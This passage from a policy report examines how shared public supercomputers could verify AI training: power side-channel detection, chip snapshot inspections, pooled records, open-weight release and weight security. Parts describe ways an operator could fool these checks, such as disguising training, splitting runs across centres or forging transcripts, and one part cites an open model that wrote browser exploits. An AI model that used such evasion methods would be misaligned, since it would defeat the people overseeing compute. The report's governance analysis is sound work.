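These readings pass through software that a data centre's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most effective mixed inference with small updates to a few of the model's weights. A classifier not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for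 the brief drop in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The method needs physical access, and covering every chip in JUPITER would take about 24,000 probes.

A single meter on a building's power supply would be far cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second could be enough. The method spotted at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. An operator who varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed roughly two to three and a half times as much computing to reach the same result. All the power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

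It would also work less well in most shared centres. The simulation assumed that one job took 90% of the power for computing, whereas a EuroHPC machine divides its chips among many projects. EuroHPC also reserves much of its time for scientific simulations, and other work with a similar pattern of power use can set off a false alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computing that uses a lot of power. A mixed-use centre would do better with readings from individual chips or racks.

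The centre can trust those readings more than a regulator could trust similar readings from a company's own machines, because visiting users don't control the centre's machine. An inspector from a rival country would have less reason to trust the centre's readings, since the operator usually answers to the host government.

Even an accurate classifier gives only a reason to investigate further. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so a centre that ran 10,000 non-training jobs a year would get around 300 false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. During reinforcement learning, for example, chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers.

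### Whether the declared run is the real one

Shavit's proposal for this has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves the part of the model in its memory. It also records a "hash", a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the saved copy.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way.
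3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the matching transcripts.
4. The inspector re-runs a few short stretches of the training and checks that each ends close to the next saved version.

The re-run takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector learns whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules, without seeing the data or the model.

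The number of inspections is manageable. Suppose a rule limits training to 10²⁵ operations, and someone uses part of JUPITER for a year to go past the limit by another 10²⁵. At an H100's theoretical speed, that extra training would occupy 317 of the 24,000 chips, or 1.3%. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in constant use has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability *q* of about 0.0125 of containing evidence, and the chance of catching the run with *s* inspections is

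1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

With 183 inspections over the year, the chance reaches 90%. At a more realistic speed the run would need more chips, so about 73 inspections would be enough. Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021.

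The unsolved problem is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the same snapshot, and researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. Repeating a training run also never gives exactly the same result, so the inspector has to allow some difference. Shavit found no simple way for a chip to detect a climate simulation and skip the snapshot, so some chips would need an exemption. A shared centre could use its job records to decide which chips to exempt.

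Secure hardware might eventually make some re-running unnecessary. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can prove which code ran without revealing the data. A developer could use this feature to show that it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet fully validated these techniques in normal use. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, so inspectors would still have to visit, match serial numbers and look for physical damage. Tampering is less of a problem at a shared centre because its users never touch the chips.

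People can provide evidence too. Three of the six approaches in Baker and colleagues' report rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, or national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need much less new technology than sensors do, but they depend on who knows about a violation and whether those people will talk. At a shared centre, support engineers often know what a project is doing and do not work for the developer.

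### A project with 5 million GPU-hours

Suppose a group of universities and companies wins 5 million GPU-hours on H100s and declares that it has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token puts the training at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 3.5 million GPU-hours at a typical speed. The declaration is plausible because the centre's log shows a ten-week job on 2,048 chips, which used about that many GPU-hours, and many small jobs that used the other 1.5 million.

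The log also limits how large any hidden run could have been. At the typical speed, all 5 million hours provide 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk. But the theoretical maximum is 1.8 × 10²⁵, so an inspector can't tell from the hours alone whether the group stayed below the threshold. To cross it, the group would have had to run the chips at 56% of their maximum speed throughout, which is high but possible. With 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, 28% of that higher maximum would be enough. The inspector therefore also needs to know how busy the chips were and which number format they used.

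The small jobs need checking as well. A single run using 1.5 million GPU-hours could train a second model with about 130 billion parameters. This is much less likely if each job used only eight chips, because eight chips running all year supply just 70,000 GPU-hours. To train such a model, the jobs would have had to combine their results, which network records might show.

None of these records would show what the model was for, because training on medical textbooks leaves much the same log as training on computer viruses. Nor would they show how capable the model is, since a team with better methods can get a stronger model from the same number of operations. Measuring capability requires testing the model itself.

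Even the size limit covers only the project's own computing, which may not be all the computing used to make the model. If the group had started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the total would also include the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train it. Shavit's system would address this by requiring developers to start each run from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce, but it would need an exception for the many users of shared centres who adapt existing models.

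### Joining the records

A team can train a model partly at one centre, then copy it to another and continue there. Teams can have good reasons to do this, as in EuroHPC's federated training projects. But two awards of 5 million GPU-hours, one at each centre, would together provide 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations at the typical speed. That total is above the EU threshold, but each centre would see only a project below it.

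Heim and colleagues compare deliberately splitting a training run among providers to dividing a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. They argue that this would be difficult for a frontier model. If a limit is slightly above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. The argument is weaker for a limit well below the frontier, such as the EU's.

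To combine their records, centres would need to identify users in the same way, including who controls a company, and count computing in the same units. They would also have to report how fast a project was using computing, not just the total, so that an inspector could notice a large run before it finished. EuroHPC could do this for the hours it awards, but host countries keep their own records, and no public body can add up a team's hours on Leonardo, Isambard-AI and a commercial cloud. Centres could limit the loss of privacy by sharing only the totals for large projects.

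### Confidentiality and small users

The sensors that recognise training can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Their probe takes 10 million readings a second, whereas the building meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needs only two. A slow meter reveals much less, so it is the better choice wherever it is accurate enough. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine any monitoring device before it is installed and restrict what it can send out.

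Users would also have to agree to a new use of their data. LUMI's terms let its operator examine files and software for security and maintenance, but passing such information to a foreign inspector would serve a different purpose. Under European data protection law, the centre would need a legal basis for sharing any personal data.

Small users could face the heaviest burden. In Shavit's system, a developer must keep a transcript for every training run on an inspected chip, because a fragment of a model doesn't reveal how large the whole run was. A company that trains one huge model would keep one long transcript, but random inspections at a shared centre would mostly select chips used by doctoral students and start-ups, each of whom would need to have kept a transcript. If the centre's job records show that a project received 20,000 GPU-hours, inspectors can usually ignore it. A threshold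 of one million GPU-hours, for example, would exempt all but the largest awards.

Cost matters for large users too. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in computing costs much more easily than a 20% increase.

### A test site

Shared public machines have about 0.5% of the world's AI computing, and anyone who wants to break a rule can rent or buy chips elsewhere. Their records therefore can't show that the world is obeying a limit. The machines could still be very useful for testing which verification methods work.

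Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. They call for pilot projects and for "red teams" that try to defeat each method. A public supercomputer is a good place to do both. Its operator can see from the job log what every chip was doing, and so can test whether power readings identify that work correctly. One team could hide a training run among ordinary projects while another tried to find it. Inspectors could also practise re-running the training of Apertus, the open Swiss model, without exposing anyone's secrets.

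The tests would use little compute. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments took about 117 GPU-hours. A trial with 1,000 chips for a week would use 168,000 GPU-hours, or 0.35% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Shared centres run a mixture of simulations and AI, which makes them awkward to monitor but would also make the tests more realistic than a laboratory's. The trials would have to include an operator who was trying to cheat, because a method that worked at a cooperative university might still fail against a government that controlled its own data centres. It might also fail on chips of a different design.

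### A condition of access

Public centres could also make verification a condition for large awards. EuroHPC could require any project above one million GPU-hours to declare its main training runs in advance, keep transcripts and accept inspections.

Developers who disliked the conditions would go to a private cloud, so the conditions would mostly affect people who had nothing to hide. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch violations. But the conditions would get developers used to keeping transcripts and give governments tested rules that they could later impose on commercial providers.

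Verification would have more effect at the gigafactories, where EuroHPC could add declarations and inspections to the screening it already requires for all customers. At their minimum full size, the seven facilities would have about 4% of the AI computing capacity that the world had at the end of 2025. But the consortia would resist any condition that their competitors did not have to impose. A law for all large data centres in the EU would be fairer and cover more chips.

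### Compulsory pooling and Belfield's scheme

If countries agreed that frontier training could take place only in shared facilities, verification would be simpler because any large training run elsewhere would break the rules, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres, and the shared project would need an outside inspector. Heim and colleagues point out that a company that owns both the chips and the model has a reason to report falsely, and a joint project run by governments would have the same reason.

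Belfield's scheme keeps the two roles apart. It has four parts, which governments would build up gradually:

- National laws would require a risk assessment before a frontier training run, regular reports from large data centres, and independent tests before release.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards, check that companies and states met them, and help countries benefit from AI.
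- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI together, starting with a pilot project and later absorbing the remaining ones.

The agency would begin with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then add remote monitoring, and later visits to inspect randomly chosen chips. The IAEA, which now has 178 members, also developed slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

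Critics of the comparison argue that AI is software, which inspectors can't count like uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and that for many steps in making the chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. This is a good answer as long as frontier training needs huge data centres, but it doesn't apply to a finished model, because anyone who gets the weights can copy them without buying new chips.

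A shared pool might fit best into the agency's third task. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, which gives countries without weapons a reason to accept inspections. An AI agency could offer its members GPU-hours in return for opening their data centres to inspectors. But this would be a weak incentive for the United States and China, which have the most chips and whose frontier projects most need inspecting.

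Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another but could not tell them what Chinese developers were doing. The chip agreement would limit how fast those developers could grow, although China already has at least one data centre larger than any public machine in Europe. If the US and China agreed on a limit, each would need to let the other's inspectors into its private data centres to verify it. Tests on shared machines could show the inspectors which instruments to bring.

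## Could shared compute spread dangerous AI capabilities?

Shared machines give computing to people who could not otherwise afford it, and some of them might build something harmful. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Some AI abilities are dangerous when many people have them.
2. Computing limits who can build models with those abilities.
3. Public programmes loosen that limit.
4. The programmes' checks would not catch the dangerous cases.

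If all this is true, public programmes speed up capability diffusion, the spread of an AI ability from the few who had it first to many others. The checks would probably miss much of this, because the programmes ask about users and their plans but rarely test finished models. The rest of the argument holds for only some kinds of model.

### Abilities that are dangerous in many hands

The clearest recent example comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users as updates. The model used these fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only has to click once. Expert hackers could already do this, but far more people have $1,000 than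 have the necessary skills.

Software defenders can respond by shipping updates faster and using the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Defense may be harder in biology. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Wide access is therefore most worrying for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders.

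### Which of them need a lot of computing

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and computing is a real barrier at that scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No university could spend that much, and no public programme would pay for it.

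Some specialised models need far less computing. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. That is about 70 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost $210 at $3 an hour. India's portal automatically approves requests for up to 70 times as much computing. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Adapting an existing model or removing its safeguards also takes little computing. In all these cases, a would-be attacker is more likely to lack data, expertise or a laboratory than computing.

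### How falling costs spread abilities

Where computing is a barrier, it gets lower every year. Pilz and colleagues describe the relationship between money and performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training, *f*ₕ converts it into operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into the model's performance, *p*. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better training methods improve *f*ₐ. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations AI chips deliver per dollar doubles every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together these trends would divide the cost of training to a given accuracy by about 3.6 each year. This is consistent with the price of training one standard image classifier, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

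Such improvements have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described earlier for training data. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders' models improve too. The biggest spenders therefore encounter each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and others reach it later.

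Because of the access effect, a public award of the same size can do more over time. Britain's largest awards, 1.4 million GPU-hours, provide about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4. If training methods for language models have improved as fast as those for image recognition, such an award could already be enough to train a model that matches GPT-4, having reached that point about two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. At the same rate, a EuroHPC Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU-hours would be enough about six years after the release. The team would still need good data and engineers who knew the newer methods.

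The cost of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall. Estimates for individual tests vary much more, from about threefold to more than twentyfold on two sets of mathematics problems. At Epoch AI's rate, one of the $1,000 Firefox attacks would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after that. At a fivefold rate, it would cost $200 and then $40. Closing public computing systems would not stop the costs of using and training models from falling.

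The leaders' head start gives everyone else some time to prepare. If a leading developer finds that its newest model can write browser attacks, software companies can strengthen their products before weaker developers catch up. The head start helps less when an ability can only improve up to a certain point. Once many people have a model good enough to carry out a certain attack, the leader's better model may offer little extra protection.

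### What public computing adds

Someone with money and something to hide would do better to rent chips from a cloud company than to apply for public compute. The computing time in a Fast Lane award would cost about $150,000 to rent at three dollars an hour, which is a lot for a student but not for a criminal gang. Cloud companies normally don't ask for a research plan, whereas a EuroHPC applicant must name a lead researcher, describe the project and report on it afterwards.

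Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one at all. They can download one, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best private ones:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best private models since January 2026, on Epoch AI's overall index | 4 months on average |
| The same, for cyber abilities (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Open and private models on public tests | 4–6 months |
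| Open and private models on tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The figures for public and secret tests come from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the others come from Epoch AI. The longer gap on secret tests is probably more realistic, because developers can tune a model, even by accident, to questions that are already online. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

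The public programmes covered here have about 0.5% of the world's AI computing and divide it among thousands of projects, so the models those projects produce will probably trail the best open-weight ones. The programmes therefore add little today to the spread of most dangerous capabilities.

Public machines do expand access for people who lack money but have a university post or a registered start-up. These people get free advice from engineers as well as free computing time, and the advice may be worth more to a newcomer. If cloud companies had to screen their customers strictly and public centres did not, public machines would also become easier to get access to than commercial ones.

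### A user who trains a harmful model

The least likely case is a user deliberately training a large harmful model from scratch on a public machine. The user would need hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, a false proposal that convinces expert reviewers, and months of work on machines whose operators log every job.

A small project is easier to hide. Suppose a user gets 5,000 GPU-hours for a customer-service chatbot and spends 200 of them training an open-weight model to write convincing fraudulent emails. The bill would look normal, and no committee would have read the plan because the portal approves requests automatically. But if a stricter portal had refused the request, the fraudster could have rented the same 200 hours on a commercial cloud for only $600.

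Honest researchers may pose a larger risk than dishonest ones. A biologist might build a model that predicts which mutations help a virus spread, in order to design vaccines, and then publish it as good scientific practice requires. Other people could then misuse the model, even though every check on the biologist's identity and purpose had worked.

### A legitimate model with open weights

European law encourages this kind of publication. In Article 12b(11) of the gigafactory regulation, the Council of the European Union allowed free computing time for open frontier models at both AI Factories and gigafactories, and let member states add their own hours. Developers who receive this time must make the models widely available in Europe.

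There are good reasons for this. Outsiders can study an open model's inner workings, check the developer's claims and fix the model's flaws. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to an American company. Speakers of small languages can adapt it without waiting for a large developer to take an interest. If the model's developer goes bankrupt, users can keep running it.

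But nobody can take back released weights. A company that offers a model as an online service can block an abusive customer or withdraw the model when someone discovers a danger. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Testing before release also can't find every danger, because people keep inventing better ways to use a model. A model that looks safe at release may look less safe months later, after someone has worked out how to combine it with new tools.

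It makes sense to weigh these points by comparing a new model with those people can already download. EUROPA, the winner of EuroHPC's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, will have at most about a fortieth of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4. If its model is no better than existing open models at finding software flaws or planning work with pathogens, releasing it adds almost no danger, and the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. If it is much better at either, EuroHPC should treat release as a separate decision, whatever the competition promised.

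This comparison depends on what other developers do. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that policy analysts thought China might soon tighten its approach to open-weight models because of security risks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese developers also risk falling up to nine months behind their competitors. If China stopped releasing its best weights, open models would improve more slowly, and within a year or two a publicly funded European model could be the most capable one that anyone could download. Releasing a European model, which would add almost nothing to the capabilities already available in 2026, might then add a lot.

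### Weights stolen from a research centre

A thief who copies a model's weights pays only to run the model, not to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by which attackers each should usually stop.

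| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
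| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require but disagreed about the top two. Some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

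European supercomputing centres have already had one serious break-in. In May 2020 attackers got into at least a dozen machines in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). They used logins stolen from universities in China and Poland. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that the centre in Jülich, Germany, which now runs JUPITER, had to shut down three systems.

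In a June 2026 talk, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, explained how the attack spread. Researchers often have accounts on several supercomputers. To avoid repeatedly typing passwords, they use SSH keys, files that let one computer log in to another. A user's account also lists the machines the user has visited and often contains settings for reaching them. An intruder who took over one account could therefore see which machines to try next, and could log in to them using a key that had no passphrase. The operators of those machines could not check whether users' keys had passphrases.

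At Bath the attackers reached a machine with 400 users. Staff believed the intruders had compromised it, but found no evidence either way of whether they had taken anything. The university switched it off on 13 May and brought it back nine days later. Warnings travelled slowly. Jülich told the German office of Cray, the manufacturer of Edinburgh's national supercomputer, ARCHER. That office told Cray's British office, which told ARCHER's staff. Some of the Bath team's emails about the incident ended up in spam folders. News reports said the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects this may have been a cover. Six years later, the public still doesn't know how the attack worked.

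Centres have improved since then. ARCHER began to require a password as well as a key with a passphrase, and Bath's newer system has two sets of login machines, which usually lets staff update one while users work on the other. Centres keep many details of their defences private, so outsiders can only compare them roughly with RAND's levels, but a well-run centre probably meets much of SL1 and SL2.

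SL3 is much harder for shared centres to meet because it conflicts with how they work. RAND would let only a few people access the weights, and only through software that prevents copying. At a shared centre, hundreds of people run their own programs, lead researchers add new team members, and users expect to download their results. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes in a common format. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second research connection in about 11 minutes, and the transfer might go unnoticed because scientists often move files of that size.

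SL3 also calls for very frequent software updates. Davenport said emptying Bath's machine for an update could take a week or more because some jobs ran for a week, which made it hard to update more than once a year. He thinks cloud companies such as Amazon handle this better.

Shared public computers currently hold little worth stealing. The developers of Apertus and TildeOpen published their weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. The risk will grow if companies train private models at gigafactories, or if a safety institute uses a shared machine to build deliberately dangerous models for experiments. Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pass on some training methods in a brief conversation, or by letting someone see a screen. Research centres exist partly to spread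 such methods, so better security for the weights would protect only part of what a rival might want.

### Another state-backed developer

The EU hopes gigafactories will help Europe develop frontier models. According to the Council of the European Union, regions that can build and use such models at scale "will lead in global innovation". If the plan works, one more group will have whatever dangerous capabilities those models bring.

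*Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), a report by a group that works on global catastrophic risks, gave three reasons to doubt that EuroHPC would produce such a developer. The big technology companies would have far more chips, EuroHPC's rules prevented any one company from using most of a machine, and Europe's leading AI companies could already get computing elsewhere. The difference in spending still supports this conclusion. The €10 billion of public money planned for all seven gigafactories over several years is roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in three or four months.

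A developer in second or third place would rarely be the first to create a dangerous capability, but it could still make that capability harder to contain. If the leading companies agreed not to release models that can design toxins, the agreement would work only until a developer outside it caught up. Each new developer also adds staff who could be bribed and weights that could be stolen, and makes its own decisions about release. A state-backed developer has one advantage over a private one, which is that the government funding it can set conditions before training starts. Whether it would also speed up a race depends mostly on whether it replaces other projects or adds to them.

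### The case for sharing computing anyway

Keeping computing scarce would also do harm. Bas and Acelas argue that leading AI companies can pursue only a few lines of safety research at once and neglect more speculative ideas. They recommend lower minimum requirements for AI projects, so that more people can work on trustworthy AI. They also want the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to have its own computing budget for evaluating advanced systems. Outsiders can contribute to safety research. For example, OpenAI built on experiments that Geodesic ran on Isambard-AI.

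Regulators and journalists also need independent experts who can check what companies tell them. A professor who has never trained a large model will find it hard to judge whether a company's safety test was serious. If the only people with that experience work for a handful of developers, governments must either trust those developers or hire from them.

If only a few companies controlled very capable AI, they could decide who benefits from it and on what terms, and a government could use that concentration against its opponents. Pilz and colleagues see an advantage in having few leading developers, because governments can supervise them more easily and so address the most severe risks, at least for a time. But supervision requires skilled people with their own computers, and public computing is one of the few ways to provide them.

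I don't expect these benefits to need the largest awards. One training run in the AI Security Institute's study of data poisoning took at most about 14,000 GPU-hours. A programme could therefore give small and medium-sized awards freely and be cautious only with the largest projects and the few subjects where a small model can do great harm.

### Extra review for large or sensitive projects

EuroHPC could require closer review of any project above one million GPU-hours, which is enough to train a model with about 110 billion parameters. The average project in India received 39,000 hours, so the rule would affect few users. The developers would say in advance what they expected the model to be able to do, how they would protect it and whether they planned to publish it. Testers would examine it during training and again before release.

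If testing took 2% of a million-hour award, it would use 20,000 GPU-hours, worth about $60,000. Specialists' time would be a bigger problem. Computing centres could share one team of testers or pay a national safety institute to do the work. Review would add little delay to EuroHPC's largest scientific awards, which already take four to six months. Delay would matter more in the Large Scale mode for industry, where companies expect an answer within ten working days, so the first check there should cover only the plan.

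A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If the computing needed for a given performance halved every nine months, then three years from now a project with 62,500 GPU-hours could do what takes a million today. EuroHPC would have to either lower the threshold regularly, which would subject more and more ordinary users to it, or compare each project with the best open models of the day.

No size limit would catch the AlphaFold-sized biology models. For those, the application form could ask whether a project involves dangerous pathogens, toxins, attacks on computer systems or the removal of a model's safeguards. If the applicant answered yes, an expert would review the request, however small. This would delay some legitimate vaccine and security research, and applicants could lie. But a false answer would give an operator such as LUMI's clear grounds to suspend the account.

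### Secure areas

A centre could set aside part of its machine for models that should stay private. That part would have tighter access, no direct internet connection and staff who inspect the data that leaves it. SL3 is a realistic first target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for the highest level, but few public projects would justify the cost.

The extra security would slow researchers down. They could not install software freely or work from home as easily, and a fault that takes an hour to fix on an open machine might take a day. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such restrictions. Some thought that no more than a few dozen people should have access to a powerful model's weights, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

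Idle chips cost money too. If JUPITER reserved 1,000 of its chips (about 4%) for a secure area and they sat unused half the time, it would lose 4.4 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $13 million. One secure area for all of EuroHPC would waste less than one at every centre. Most users should stay outside it, because a team that plans to publish its weights next month gains little from protecting them until then.

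### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in steps. It might first give access to a few testers, then offer the model more widely as an online service, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Article 12b(11) seems to allow this, since it requires that models be widely available to European authorities, scientists and businesses but does not explicitly require weights that anyone in the world can download. EuroHPC could define "open" in the rules of each competition.

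Someone would have to pay for the online service, and running a model on 64 chips for six months would take 280,000 GPU-hours, or about $840,000 at three dollars an hour. Scientists who want to study the model's inner workings would have to wait or apply for special access, and hospitals could not yet run it on their own computers. A long delay could also make the model pointless, because open models are only months behind the frontier. A European model that spent a year in testing might come out when better ones were already free to download.

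The delay can be short if testers know what to look for. Public projects trail the leading companies, so the companies will usually have encountered a dangerous ability before a public project's model can have it. If governments arranged for the companies to share these findings with public testers, as Pilz and colleagues recommend, a test for that ability could be ready before the public model was. EuroHPC would also need to decide before training which results would stop a release, because a team that has spent a year and several million GPU-hours on a model meant to be open will be reluctant to keep it closed.
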